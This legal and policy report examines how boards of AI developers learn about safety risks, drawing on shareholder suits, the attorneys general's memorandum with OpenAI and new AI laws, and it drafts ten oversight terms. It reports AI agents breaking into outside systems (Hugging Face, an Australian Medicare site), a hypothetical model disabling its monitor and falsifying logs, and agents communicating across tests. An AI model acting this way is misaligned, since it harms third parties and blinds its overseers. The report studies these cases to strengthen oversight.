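| Who negotiated | Pension funds' lawyers, after suing | Two attorneys general, before a restructuring |
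| What the company received | A release from legal claims | No objection to its restructuring |
| Judge's approval | Yes, after a hearing with objectors | None required by the memorandum |
| Required reports to the committee | Named executives, listed subjects, at least every six months | The chair receives what the company's directors receive |
| Power to stop a product | Not in the terms | Yes |
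| Way for staff to bypass management | An ombudsperson, for one group of employees | Not in the memorandum |
| Duration | 4 or 5 years | No end date |
| Who can enforce | Shareholders, through the Court of Chancery | The attorneys general |
| What is public | The governance terms, but not the committee's papers | The memorandum, but not the contract behind the committee's approval right |

Boeing's shareholders won stronger terms than the attorneys general on routine information, but weaker ones on authority and duration, probably because the two groups were trying to fix different problems. Boeing's directors had not heard enough about safety, while the attorneys general worried that investors would take control of a charity's work.

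An attorney general is also a more durable enforcer than a shareholder. Unlike Massey's shareholders, a state can't lose its standing in a merger, and it doesn't need a fee to make the work worthwhile. 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview with Tyler Whitmer, one of the lawyers behind Not For Private Gain, describes the agreements as giving the states "additional hooks" on top of their existing powers. But enforcement depends entirely on two elected officials and their successors, who have many other companies to watch. The people OpenAI's mission is meant to benefit are not parties to the memorandum.

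#### The investigations of autumn 2026

Both states responded to the Hugging Face attack. California opened an investigation in September and had served a subpoena by 2 October (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). Delaware also served a subpoena, according to *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026). California then sued the nonprofit and the company in November (ABC News, *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards*, 2026).

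California went from opening an investigation to filing a complaint in under three months, much faster than any shareholder suit. Alphabet's shareholders waited more than four years between their first records demand and a settlement.

The agreement may not have been necessary for California's lawsuit. The first page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Those laws apply to businesses generally, so California could have brought such claims against a developer that had made it no promises.

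The complaint also casts doubt on how well the agreement kept the state informed. The memorandum commits OpenAI to working with Bonta's office before their regular meetings so that the office receives "timely information" about operations. Yet Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public material, blog posts and redacted messages, and withheld details of other incidents. OpenAI did tell his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These are one side's allegations, but if they are accurate, regular meetings gave a state with subpoena power much less information than it wanted. A shareholder who could only demand records would probably have had even more trouble getting it.

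### Arrangements at other AI developers

Other developers have divided responsibility differently. Alphabet, for example, created its Risk and Compliance Committee as part of a shareholder settlement, and the committee has no specific duty to oversee AI.

#### Anthropic

In 2023 Anthropic, the public benefit corporation that makes the Claude models, announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose outside trustees have no financial stake in the company. They hold a special class of shares that lets them elect some of Anthropic's directors, a number that rises over time to a majority. Christiano was one of the first five trustees.

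A trust that picks directors can choose people who take safety seriously, but it doesn't follow that those people will hear about a dangerous test result. Anthropic dealt with that in a separate policy. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, as revised in October 2024, required:

- the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer to decide whether a model's safeguards were good enough, and to share the decision with the board and the trust before deployment
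- the officer to notify the board promptly of any breach of the policy that posed a material risk of catastrophe
- a way for staff to report suspected breaches to the officer anonymously, and a route to one or more directors if the report concerned the officer's own conduct.

For sudden problems, the duty to report promptly is better than a six-monthly report. But the officer judged which breaches were serious enough to report, and staff were promised a route to directors only for complaints about the officer. Boeing's ombudsperson had broader access to directors. Anthropic has since revised the policy, which it can do without asking a court or regulator.

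The trust has a similar weakness. Anthropic said when it announced the trust that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 makes it more important to know how large that supermajority must be and who holds the votes. OpenAI's shareholders, by comparison, cannot end the memorandum with California by voting.

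#### Microsoft, Meta and SpaceXAI

Microsoft reported in 2024 that an existing board committee, the Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee, provided oversight and guidance on its responsible AI policies. Below the board, a Responsible AI Council led by Microsoft's president and its chief technology officer coordinated the work. Naming a committee gives directors clear responsibility for AI, but this committee also has to cover the environment and public policy. Outsiders can't tell from the name alone how often the committee hears about AI, or whether a safety researcher could contact it directly.

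Meta's board has a committee with unusually strong reporting rights, but they concern privacy. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, imposed them in a 20-year order announced in 2019, along with a $5 billion penalty. An outside assessor reports to the committee every quarter. The committee must approve the appointment of the company's privacy compliance officers, and only the committee can remove them. These rules protect the officers much better than Boeing's settlement protected that company's ombudsperson.

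The order is a useful model for AI safety because it combines an independent source of information with job security for the people who report bad news. But it covers AI only where AI affects users' privacy, so it would not require anyone to tell Meta's directors that a new model could help someone carry out a cyberattack. Meta may have assigned that duty through its own charters or policies.

SpaceXAI's AI business began as xAI, a separate company founded by Elon Musk that SpaceX acquired in 2026. xAI was originally a public benefit corporation but had given up that status by May 2024, so its directors no longer had a statutory duty to balance profit against a public purpose. This doesn't show what SpaceXAI's directors are told about safety, because a company can set up a good reporting line without being a public benefit corporation, as Boeing did.

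## Whether an oversight suit could reach an AI developer

As of early December 2026, no shareholder appears to have publicly brought an oversight suit, or gone to court for board records, over the safety of an AI model. Shareholders have sued directors of several technology companies over AI, but mostly over copyright. A safety suit would be harder to win, mainly because a developer can take serious risks with a model without breaking any law.

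### Who owns the right shares

In Delaware, a shareholder needs only one share to bring an ordinary derivative suit, but must have owned it at the time of the directors' alleged misconduct and must normally keep it until the case ends.

The shareholders of a private developer are mostly founders, employees, investment funds and business partners, few of whom want to sue. When employees receive stock, private companies often ask them to waive their right to inspect the company's records. Someone who invests in the developer through a fund usually can't sue, because the fund is the shareholder.

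At a newly listed company, the timing rule prevents most public investors from suing over what directors did before the listing. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, so people who first bought them on the stock market can't bring a derivative suit over what its directors did or ignored that summer. Employees and early investors who already held shares then could. A new shareholder might still be able to sue over inaction after they bought their shares. If directors heard a warning in August and were still ignoring it in December, the August warning would help prove what they knew.

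New investors could also bring a securities claim if the company's prospectus misled them. But any damages would go to the investors, and such claims rarely change what information reaches the board.

### Minimum stakes

OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company's public benefit as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

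Delaware lets only shareholders with a fairly large combined stake enforce the directors' duty to balance this purpose against profit. According to FindLaw's *Delaware Code Title 8. Corporations § 367*, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the company's shares. At a listed company, the minimum is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less.

CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* put OpenAI's value at $852 billion, so meeting the 2% threshold would take a stake worth about $17 billion. Microsoft had a stake well above 2% after the 2025 restructuring, but a business partner has little reason to sue. The OpenAI nonprofit could qualify too, though most of its directors would be suing a board they sit on. In June 2026, OpenAI filed confidentially to go public, and a listing would cut the threshold to $2 million, which many pension funds could meet.

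Even a shareholder with enough stock would find the balancing duty hard to use. Delaware law protects decisions made by informed directors with no conflict of interest, unless no person of sound judgment would have approved them. If a director without a conflict balances badly, that doesn't count as bad faith under the clause that excuses directors from damages, unless the company's charter says otherwise. Experts quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) think Anthropic has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. Under the Delaware Code, a public benefit corporation must give shareholders an assessment of its success, but only every two years unless its own rules require one more often.

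An oversight claim doesn't depend on the balancing duty, so the 2% rule probably doesn't apply to it. A careful plaintiff would still avoid arguing that directors "put profit ahead of humanity", since the defendants could reply that this is really a balancing claim.

#### Texas

In May 2025 Texas allowed many of its companies to set a minimum stake that shareholders must hold to bring any derivative suit. A company can set the minimum as high as 3% of its shares if it is listed, or if it has at least 500 shareholders and has opted into the state's new protections for directors. At a company worth $1 trillion, a 3% stake would be worth $30 billion.

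| Developer | State of incorporation | Minimum stake for an oversight suit |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Delaware | None |
| Anthropic | Delaware | None, but $2 million of stock to enforce the balancing duty |
| Meta | Delaware | None |
| Microsoft | Washington | None |
| OpenAI | Delaware | None, but 2% to enforce the balancing duty while it is private |
| SpaceX, parent of SpaceXAI | Texas | Up to 3%, if the company adopts a threshold |

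Texas is harder for plaintiffs in other ways. A shareholder must first ask the board to act, so plaintiffs cannot use the demand futility argument that Boeing's shareholders used. Under the new protections, the shareholder must also prove fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's powers. Washington law is closer to Delaware's, and Washington courts have followed Delaware's approach to demand futility.

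### Getting the board's papers

A shareholder with standing still needs evidence of what the directors knew. The main way to get it is a books-and-records demand, which Delaware narrowed in March 2025. The new law covers demands made after 17 February that year.

Shareholders can now usually inspect a fixed list of formal documents, including board and committee minutes, materials given to directors in connection with an action they took, and questionnaires about directors' independence. They must describe their purpose in reasonable detail and show that each record relates specifically to it. To get anything else, such as emails, they generally need a compelling reason and clear and convincing evidence that the specific record is essential. If the company has no minutes, a judge can order it to produce a substitute.

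This could matter a great deal at an AI developer, where the first warning might be an engineer's message or an entry in a test log. A shareholder could obtain the summary prepared for directors but not a warning that management left out of it.

Routine board reports may also be harder to get. If directors hear a monthly safety briefing and do nothing further, the company could argue that they took no "action" and that the slides are therefore outside the list. The pension funds that sued over the door plug avoided this problem because they had obtained their records under the older, broader rule before filing in Delaware on 5 February 2025. Many of the papers Zurn quotes were routine board reports.

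Court rulings so far give little guidance on Delaware's 2025 limits on shareholders' access to company records. The Delaware Supreme Court's February 2026 ruling in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy* upheld the other main part of that legislation, which protects certain transactions involving conflicted directors or controlling shareholders. In August 2026 Larkin and colleagues observed that plaintiffs were still supporting oversight claims with company records, so the limits have not ended the practice.

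### Which law did the company break?

Legal risk is a much safer basis for an oversight claim than business risk. In her Boeing opinion, Zurn quotes an earlier judge: "Business risks are shades of gray; legal compliance risks are black and white."

The closest precedent for AI is probably the 2022 case about SolarWinds, a software company. Hackers hid malicious code in its product and used that code to enter customers' networks. The Court of Chancery treated cybersecurity as critical to the company but dismissed the oversight claim, partly because the shareholders had not shown that SolarWinds broke a law. Zurn cites the case for the principle that, without a legal duty, directors use business judgment to decide how much to spend on preventing outsiders' crimes.

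The same reasoning could cover much of AI risk. Suppose directors approve a model that is good at hacking, with weak safeguards, and criminals use it against a hospital. If no law required stronger safeguards, a Delaware judge may well see only a terrible business decision. The judge in SolarWinds thought bad faith over a business risk might lead to liability in an extreme case, but a shareholder would be unwise to count on being the first to prove one.

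#### The new AI laws

Several laws now give shareholders something more definite to point to.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | What developers must report |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury; regular summaries of risks from large developers' internal use of models |
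| New York's RAISE Act | Signed, and due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incidents within 72 hours of determining that one occurred |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | Serious incidents involving the most capable models, without undue delay |
| Consumer protection law | Long established | No general duty to report incidents, but companies may not deceive consumers |

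SB 53 is probably the most useful law to a shareholder. It requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they handle catastrophic risk, and to follow it. This makes part of a voluntary safety policy legally binding. If the framework requires a test before release and managers skip it, the company has broken the law, and directors who knowingly let that happen can't defend it as business judgment.

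The law also requires large developers to give employees who work on these risks an anonymous way to report serious dangers or violations. Developers must share these reports, and the company's responses, with officers and directors at least every quarter. Boeing's shareholders had to sue to win something similar. Quarterly sharing is slow, but a director who had received such a report would struggle to deny having seen it.

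However, these laws regulate what a developer discloses much more than what it may build. A company could publish a weak framework, follow it and still release a dangerous model. The definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. In California it includes a loss of control that causes death or injury, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. If an AI agent breaks into another company's computers and nobody is hurt, the incident does not automatically qualify.

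The EU rules have more substance. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and protect them against theft. The fine for a breach can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with turnover of $50 billion could be fined $1.5 billion. SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation. The difference matters in an oversight suit because a derivative plaintiff has to show harm to the company, and a $1 million fine hardly hurts a company of this size. Larger losses would more likely come from customers leaving or from lawsuits by people the model harmed.

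Consumer protection law is broader but less precise. It can make a false public promise about safety illegal, and California's unfair competition law also covers unlawful and unfair business practices. In November 2026 four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business under that law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that OpenAI did not discover the July attack on Hugging Face until days afterwards. If so, no board reporting rule would have helped during those days, because the company didn't know about the attack.

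The nonprofits' case could help shareholders later, although the nonprofits are not suing as shareholders. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reports that they accuse the companies of knowingly building technology that poses catastrophic risks, and the directors have presumably heard about the accusation. An accusation is weaker evidence than a confirmed violation. But Yim and colleagues point out that in the 2025 case about a bank's illegal overdraft fees, the court treated a former executive's complaint as a red flag and accepted that several weaker warnings could together amount to one.

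### The suits shareholders have brought

The AI suits filed in 2026 show what shareholders' lawyers currently find easiest to plead.

On 11 November, Alphabet shareholder Phil Rosen sued 13 of the company's directors and officers in federal court in California. According to Bot Mutiny's *Alphabet Shareholder Sues Pichai, Page, Brin and Board Over AI Training* (2026), he alleges that they adopted an unlawful strategy of training AI on pirated works and collecting people's voiceprints without the consent that Illinois law requires. He wants damages for Alphabet and better board oversight of copyright and biometric privacy. The defendants had not responded when Bot Mutiny's report appeared.

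Rosen argues that earlier lawsuits put the directors on notice. Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* quotes his description of a "tidal wave of litigation". But his allegations, except those about his own acts, rest on information and belief from his lawyers' investigation, and Bot Mutiny mentions no board papers. Without such papers, he may struggle to show what individual directors knew.

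Other companies' directors face similar claims:

- **Microsoft.** A shareholder sued 14 directors and officers in June over the use of copyrighted material in AI. The D&O Diary's *New Microsoft Derivative Lawsuit, Silent AI, and D&O Exposure* (2026) adds that the plaintiff accuses them of hiding problems with Copilot, the company's AI assistant.
- **Adobe.** The same article describes a similar suit from April.
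- **Apple.** A shareholder alleges that executives and directors knowingly used copyrighted works to develop its AI services, as reported in Law360's *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright Infringement*.
- **NVIDIA.** Gallagher's *AI IP Litigation and the New Frontier of D&O Risk* mentions a suit against the chip maker's board and senior executives.

An Oklahoma pension fund also sued Alphabet's directors in 2026, but over consumer privacy in general, according to Bot Mutiny's *Oklahoma Law Enforcement Retirement System Sues Alphabet Directors* (2026).

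Copyright is an attractive basis for an oversight suit. It is positive law, authors and musicians have already filed detailed complaints, and Anthropic's 2025 agreement to pay a group of authors $1.5 billion shows the potential cost. Shareholders can also argue that a developer infringed deliberately to make money, which is closer to the claim against Massey's managers than to the claim about Boeing's missing bolts.

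If an AI model harms people outside the company that developed it, those people suffer the main loss, and shareholders have a claim only for what the incident costs the company. A near miss may cost the company nothing, even if it reveals a danger that directors urgently need to know about.

Insurance may limit what future suits can achieve. The D&O Diary reports that some insurers have developed exclusions for AI-related claims, although strong competition makes them hard to impose for now. If a developer's policy excluded such claims, the parties might have little to negotiate over except governance terms.

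### The debate about extending the duty

According to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026), no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI risk as of May 2026. Lawyers and scholars are therefore arguing mostly by analogy.

*Operational AI Washing*, by the law firm Akerman, relies on the Blue Bell case and the first Boeing ruling to argue that when a risk is central to a business, the absence of structured board oversight is itself the alleged breach. On this view, safety is as central to an AI developer as clean ice cream was to Blue Bell. The argument is persuasive for a developer whose board has no oversight system at all. But the major developers have safety policies, committees or both, so it does little to help their shareholders. Both precedents also involved heavily regulated products, while the law on AI models is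 much newer and less extensive.

Sceptics worry that hindsight could distort judges' decisions. Stephen Bainbridge, a corporate law professor, argued in 2022 against extending the oversight duty to environmental and social issues, and the same objection applies to AI safety. Experts disagree about which models are dangerous, so a judge looking back after an accident could easily mistake a reasonable risk for a reckless one. The objection is much weaker when a company misses a legal deadline or breaks its own published framework, because the judge doesn't need to decide how dangerous the model was.

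A May commentary in Fortune (2026) proposes changing the law to add a "social business judgment standard", under which courts would examine how the directors of AI companies make decisions that affect society. Judges already review a board's process when it sells a company. Such a standard could reach directors who tried to oversee safety but did it badly, which the present bad-faith test generally doesn't. It might also encourage boards to collect impressive paperwork, which is already a problem with oversight law.

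People also disagree about who should protect the public. Fan and Nguyen explain that safety concerns helped shape the unusual structures at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, but critics doubt that these structures are reliable. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, examine companies that let guardians of a mission override investors. Fortune (2026) reports that only three such companies have existed: one failed, OpenAI "melted down once", and Anthropic was about to go public. According to the same article, Fried thinks OpenAI's conversion to a public benefit corporation did not solve the underlying problem.

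Three companies are too few to establish much. But if mission guardians are unreliable, shareholder suits are a poor replacement, since shareholders can lose interest in safety whenever risk is profitable. An oversight suit works better for the narrower job of making directors deal with lawbreaking they know about.

### A developer that never told its board

In a hypothetical case, the directors of a listed Delaware AI developer receive a safety report every month. In March, a model the company uses internally disables part of the software that monitors it and falsifies a log to hide this. The company's researchers conclude that the episode shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, so California law requires the company to report it to the state within 15 days. A manager marks the episode as "resolved" and the company doesn't report it. The monthly report to directors includes only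 a count of resolved issues.

In July the model does the same thing again, this time while breaking into a hospital network. The hospital sues, customers leave and the company loses $3 billion. A pension fund that has held shares for five years decides to act.

The fund has standing because it owned its shares in March and July, and an oversight claim needs no minimum stake. A fund that bought in May would have trouble suing over the missed report, though it might challenge what directors did afterwards.

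The fund would probably obtain the board minutes. It might have to argue for access to the monthly reports if directors took no action on them, and it probably wouldn't get the researchers' messages. It could learn what happened in March from the hospital's lawsuit, a state investigation or a whistleblower. Together, that evidence and the board papers would show that the directors were not told.

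The fund could first argue that the directors had no system for overseeing safety. This would probably fail because they received monthly reports. The argument would be stronger if, much as at Blue Bell, the reports covered other subjects and nobody had arranged for the board to hear about legally reportable incidents. Even then, a judge might see a monthly safety report as a seriously flawed but good-faith attempt at oversight.

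The red-flags claim would very likely fail as well. The March incident was a clear violation of law and closely resembled the July disaster, so it would have been a strong red flag if the directors had seen it, but they saw only a number in a column of resolved issues. Boeing's directors had much the same defence over removal records.

Officers also owe a duty of oversight, and an executive who knowingly hid the incident might be liable. But if the directors are innocent and independent of that executive, they can decide impartially whether to sue, so the fund can't sue in their place. By keeping the directors ignorant, the cover-up would therefore help protect the executives from this suit too. At Anthropic, the trust's role in choosing directors could make it harder to show that the directors are too close to management.

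The result could change with a few extra facts:

- An employee reported the March incident through the anonymous channel, and the directors received the disclosure in April. If they did nothing, the fund would have a strong red-flag claim.
- Management told the directors in April that the company was missing its legal deadlines, and they agreed to fix this after a profitable product launch. This would resemble the bank whose directors took a year and a half to end illegal fees.
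- The minutes show that the directors asked management to keep incidents out of the board papers. A judge could infer that they were deliberately avoiding bad news.

The absence of the quarterly disclosures might also matter. If directors knew that the law required the company to share them but never asked why none had arrived, the fund could argue that the directors had consciously stopped monitoring. That argument would be new, and the company could reply that no employee had made a disclosure.

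If the company's proxy statement had said that directors promptly heard about serious incidents, the fund might do better with a federal claim for misleading shareholders than with an oversight claim. In December 2024, a federal judge in Virginia let claims about Boeing's disclosures proceed but dismissed the oversight claims in the same suit because Delaware was a better place to decide them. Many of the recent AI suits include a disclosure claim, perhaps for this reason. A disclosure claim depends on whether the company described its oversight honestly, so the company could avoid a similar claim next time by promising less.

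California's attorney general would have a much easier case. The state would need to prove that the company failed to report the March incident, and would not have to show that any director knew.

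## Terms for an AI developer, drafted from the cases

An AI developer's board could adopt better reporting rules without waiting for a lawsuit, or a judge or attorney general could secure them in a settlement. The ten terms below were drafted for this report. No company, court or regulator has adopted them, and a real negotiation would change many of the numbers. Each term is based on an earlier settlement or order and is meant to fix a weakness that the cases exposed. In the draft, "the committee" means the board safety committee of a large developer.

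### The draft terms

#### 1. The committee's remit and independence

Boeing agreed to put only independent directors on its safety committee, while Massey's president sat on the committee that oversaw mine safety. But an independent committee can still focus on the wrong risks. PG&E's reforms focused more on gas pipelines than on power lines, shortly before its power lines started a deadly fire, and the charter of Alphabet's new committee doesn't mention AI. OpenAI's committee can halt a release, but that power is little help if an experimental model does damage during testing.

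> The board must have a safety committee of at least three directors, none of whom has worked for the company in the past five years. The committee oversees every model from the start of training, even if the company does not plan to release it. It may delay or stop training, internal use or release, and only a recorded vote of the full board can overrule it. Once a year, it lists and ranks the ways the company's models could cause mass casualties or more than $1 billion of damage, and explains how it ranked them.

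The full board could still overrule the committee, because it remains responsible for running the company, but it would have to do so on the record.

#### 2. Expertise and staff

Boeing's settlement required at least three directors with relevant expertise, while Alphabet's required none. But expert directors still depend on the papers they receive, so it may be better to copy Pfizer's settlement, which gave the committee its own budget.

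> At least two committee members must have worked on testing AI models, on computer security or on safety in another hazardous industry, and at least one must come from outside the AI industry. Members may not own shares in a competitor, and must publish any income they have received from an AI developer in the past five years. The committee has a budget of at least $5 million a year and hires at least two full-time analysts, who work only for it.

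For comparison, Alphabet spent $78 million on its central compliance program in 2024.

#### 3. A safety chief who answers to the committee

Boeing's safety chief had to report to directors, but a reporting duty is less useful if management can replace the person who reports. The Federal Trade Commission's order on Meta deals with this by letting only a board committee remove the company's privacy compliance officers.

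Pay matters too. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Other executives would find it hard to pressure a founder, but a founder presumably also stands to gain a lot of money if the company succeeds.

> The chief safety officer reports to the committee. The committee must approve the officer's appointment and pay, and only the committee can dismiss the officer. No part of the officer's pay may depend on revenue, the share price or a release date. The officer meets the committee without other executives present at least every two months.

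The ban on pay tied to the share price would rule out most founders and make the job harder to fill, since AI companies pay senior staff largely in shares. A negotiator might have to accept a cap on such pay instead.

#### 4. Notice of incidents

Boeing aimed to tell directors about significant incidents within 24 hours, or as soon as practicable, but left management to decide which incidents were significant. At OpenAI, some staff noticed in May 2026 that agents from separate tests were communicating, but did not understand what it meant. The draft therefore uses a fixed list of events to report, and the time limit for reporting starts before anyone has finished interpreting them.

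> Within 24 hours after anyone at the company records a listed event, the chief safety officer must tell every committee member in writing, even if staff are still investigating. The listed events are (a) a model enters an outside system without permission, (b) a model disables, evades or deceives the software that monitors it, (c) a safeguard is not running where company policy requires it, and (d) someone steals or leaks a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Within 72 hours after the record, the company must also warn any outside organisation the event affected. A warning counts only when a named person at that organisation has confirmed receiving it.

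#### 5. An ombudsperson for everyone who works on models

Boeing's ombudsperson could go straight to directors, but served only the employees who certify planes for the regulator, and reported to an executive. The job may also carry legal risk. Zurn's opinion lists Mark Fava, whom Boeing appointed to it, among the people the pension funds sued over the door plug, although she describes nothing he did wrong. An ombudsperson needs a lawyer who doesn't work for the company.

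> Anyone who works on the company's models, including a contractor, may raise a concern with the ombudsperson in confidence. Only the committee can hire or dismiss the ombudsperson or set their pay. The ombudsperson may contact any director at any time. Every quarter, the ombudsperson meets the committee without management present and reports the number of concerns raised on each subject. The company pays for the ombudsperson's own lawyer.

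The count of reports by subject is based on what happened at Boeing, where employees filed 35 reports about the removal records procedure over about five years and nobody seems to have shown the directors the total.

#### 6. Staff messages and agent logs

Alphabet agreed to preserve chat messages once an employee is under a legal hold. Scott+Scott's stipulation covers the original, edited and deleted versions of each message, which is worth copying. But a legal hold usually comes after a problem has started.

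An AI agent's log is even more important, because it may be the only record of what the agent did. Routine screening of logs seems feasible. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on automated monitoring of the company's internal use of models, including during training and evaluations.

> The company keeps the work messages of its research, safety and security teams for three years, including edited and deleted text. It keeps the log of every agent run that could reach an outside system for two years. Within seven days of each run, software screens the log for unauthorised access and a person reviews anything the software flags. Conversations with the ombudsperson are exempt.

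Some employees will write less frankly if they know that the company keeps everything, which is one reason for the exemption.

#### 7. An outside evaluator and an internal audit

Massey's settlement gave outside auditors up to two years for their first review, and the mine exploded before that deadline. AI developers already work with outside evaluators on much shorter timelines, but the developers largely set the terms.

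METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, reviewed parts of Anthropic's August risk report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report.

METR had far more data for a later investigation into how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and it could tell readers when a redaction mattered. Even so, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers move faster. That concern may justify keeping the details from competitors, but not from Anthropic's own directors.

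> Every six months, an outside evaluator chosen by the committee sends its full report to the committee and management on the same day. Management may reply to the report but may not edit, delay or withhold it. The company may redact the public version, and the evaluator may say where a redaction hides important evidence. Two weeks before the company publishes a safety report, the evaluator compares it with the internal version and lists for the committee any differences that could change a reader's conclusions. An internal audit team, which also reports to the committee, tests every quarter whether each safeguard is running.

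A lapse in Anthropic's bioweapon filters shows why the last part is necessary. These filters are supposed to stop a model from helping someone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that they were not running on contractors' chats from May 2025 until April 2026. An incident deadline has no effect until somebody notices the problem, and a quarterly test might have caught this one about eight months sooner.

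#### 8. Spending against a published baseline

Alphabet's $500 million promise had no baseline, and worked out at less per year than one of its existing programs cost.

> Before the terms begin, the company publishes how much it spent on safety in the previous financial year, what share of its research spending this was, and what it counted as safety. Its outside auditor checks the figures. Each year the company must spend at least the same amount and at least the same share on safety. Spending more in one year does not lower the minimum for the next.

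The share matters at a company that grows quickly. If a developer spent $200 million on safety out of a $4 billion research budget, its baseline share would be 5%, and the minimum would rise to $500 million when the budget reached $10 billion. Still, this is probably the least important of the ten terms, because a company can meet a spending target and learn very little.

#### 9. Duration, public reporting and enforcement

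Most of Boeing's terms had to last only four years, and Alphabet's board can change several of its terms by itself. Massey's shareholders lost the right to enforce their settlement's terms when another company bought Massey, and the miners never had that right.

The terms last for five years and bind any company that buys the developer. The developer pays for an independent monitor, who checks compliance every quarter and may ask the court to enforce the terms. An organisation that did not receive a warning on time may also go to court. Only the court can change the terms. Each year the committee publishes how many listed events it heard about, how many notices were late, which thresholds the developer crossed, and how often the committee delayed or restricted a model.

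If a board adopted the terms voluntarily, no court would supervise its compliance. The board could put the terms in the company's charter, which directors cannot amend without a shareholder vote, but a few founders with most of the votes could still remove the terms.

#### 10. Thresholds that force a decision

The first nine terms would give directors a lot to read. At Boeing, fuller reports helped protect the directors from liability but seldom required them to decide anything. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, welcomes Anthropic's August report but says it is 186 pages long. A part-time director could easily miss the most important page in a report of that length.

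Boeing already had at least one numerical limit. Zurn mentions presentations showing that the amount of debris left in planes was above the company's "internal control line". But she describes no decision the directors had to make when Boeing crossed it, so the draft attaches a decision to each limit.

> Each year the committee sets thresholds in writing. If the company crosses one, the chief safety officer must tell the committee within 24 hours. Within seven days of that notice, the committee must decide whether to stop, restrict or continue the activity, and record its reasons on one page. Reports to the committee begin with the thresholds the company has crossed, and routine material goes in an appendix.

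A first set of thresholds might be:

| Threshold | What the committee must decide |
|---|---|
| A finding by an evaluator, auditor or regulator stays open for two quarters | Whether to insist on a different remedy or pause the activity |
| The same safeguard or procedure fails three times in 12 months | Whether to replace it |
| Five people raise the same concern within 12 months | Whether to order an independent investigation |
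| The company estimates that AI has made its research 1.5 times as fast | Whether its safeguards can keep up |
| Any event on the incident list | Whether similar work may continue |

The numbers are guesses, but Boeing's record gives some idea of how they would work. Its parts-removal procedure was involved in 16 compliance issues between 2018 and 2023. At least one of those six years must have had three or more, so the rule about repeated failures would have brought the procedure to the directors before the door plug blew out. The two-quarter rule would have made them reconsider incorrect stamping well before it had stayed "steady" for three years, if an auditor or regulator had recorded it as a finding.

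Managers could try to avoid the thresholds, for example by closing a finding and opening a nearly identical one, so the monitor would have to look for this. The committee might also set its limits so low that it spends every week approving exceptions. It could then raise them but would have to record why.

### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In November, the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the incident, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the sequence of events.

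OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal model without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get private data from another Australian health agency, then found a way to run its own instructions on the Medicare site's server. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent reached both public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records or personal information.

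OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after searching through billions of past agent runs. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the site, on 10 September. It used an address meant for security tips from the public, and nobody there noticed the message for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator heard about the breach nine days after the email was sent. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the disclosure had taken "way too long", according to Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*.

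No public source shows whether or when OpenAI told its directors or its Safety and Security Committee. The table compares the known dates with the deadlines the draft would have set.

| Step | What happened | Draft, if log screening had worked | Draft, if log screening had failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company identifies the breach | By 12 August | 26 June | 12 August |
| Committee hears of it | Not public | 27 June | 13 August |
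| Services Australia receives a warning | Email sent 10 September | 29 June | 15 August |
| Committee decides whether similar work may continue | Not public | 4 July | 20 August |

The 72-hour deadline alone would have brought the warning forward by 26 days, and effective log screening could have brought it forward by 73. Most of the delay came before OpenAI had documented the breach, when no reporting deadline could have helped.

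Early screening of the Australian breach might also have prevented OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face in July. A committee that learned of the breach in late June would have had to decide by 4 July whether agents like this one could keep their internet access. It might have restricted them in time, but the directors could also have noted that no patient records were stolen and let the tests continue.

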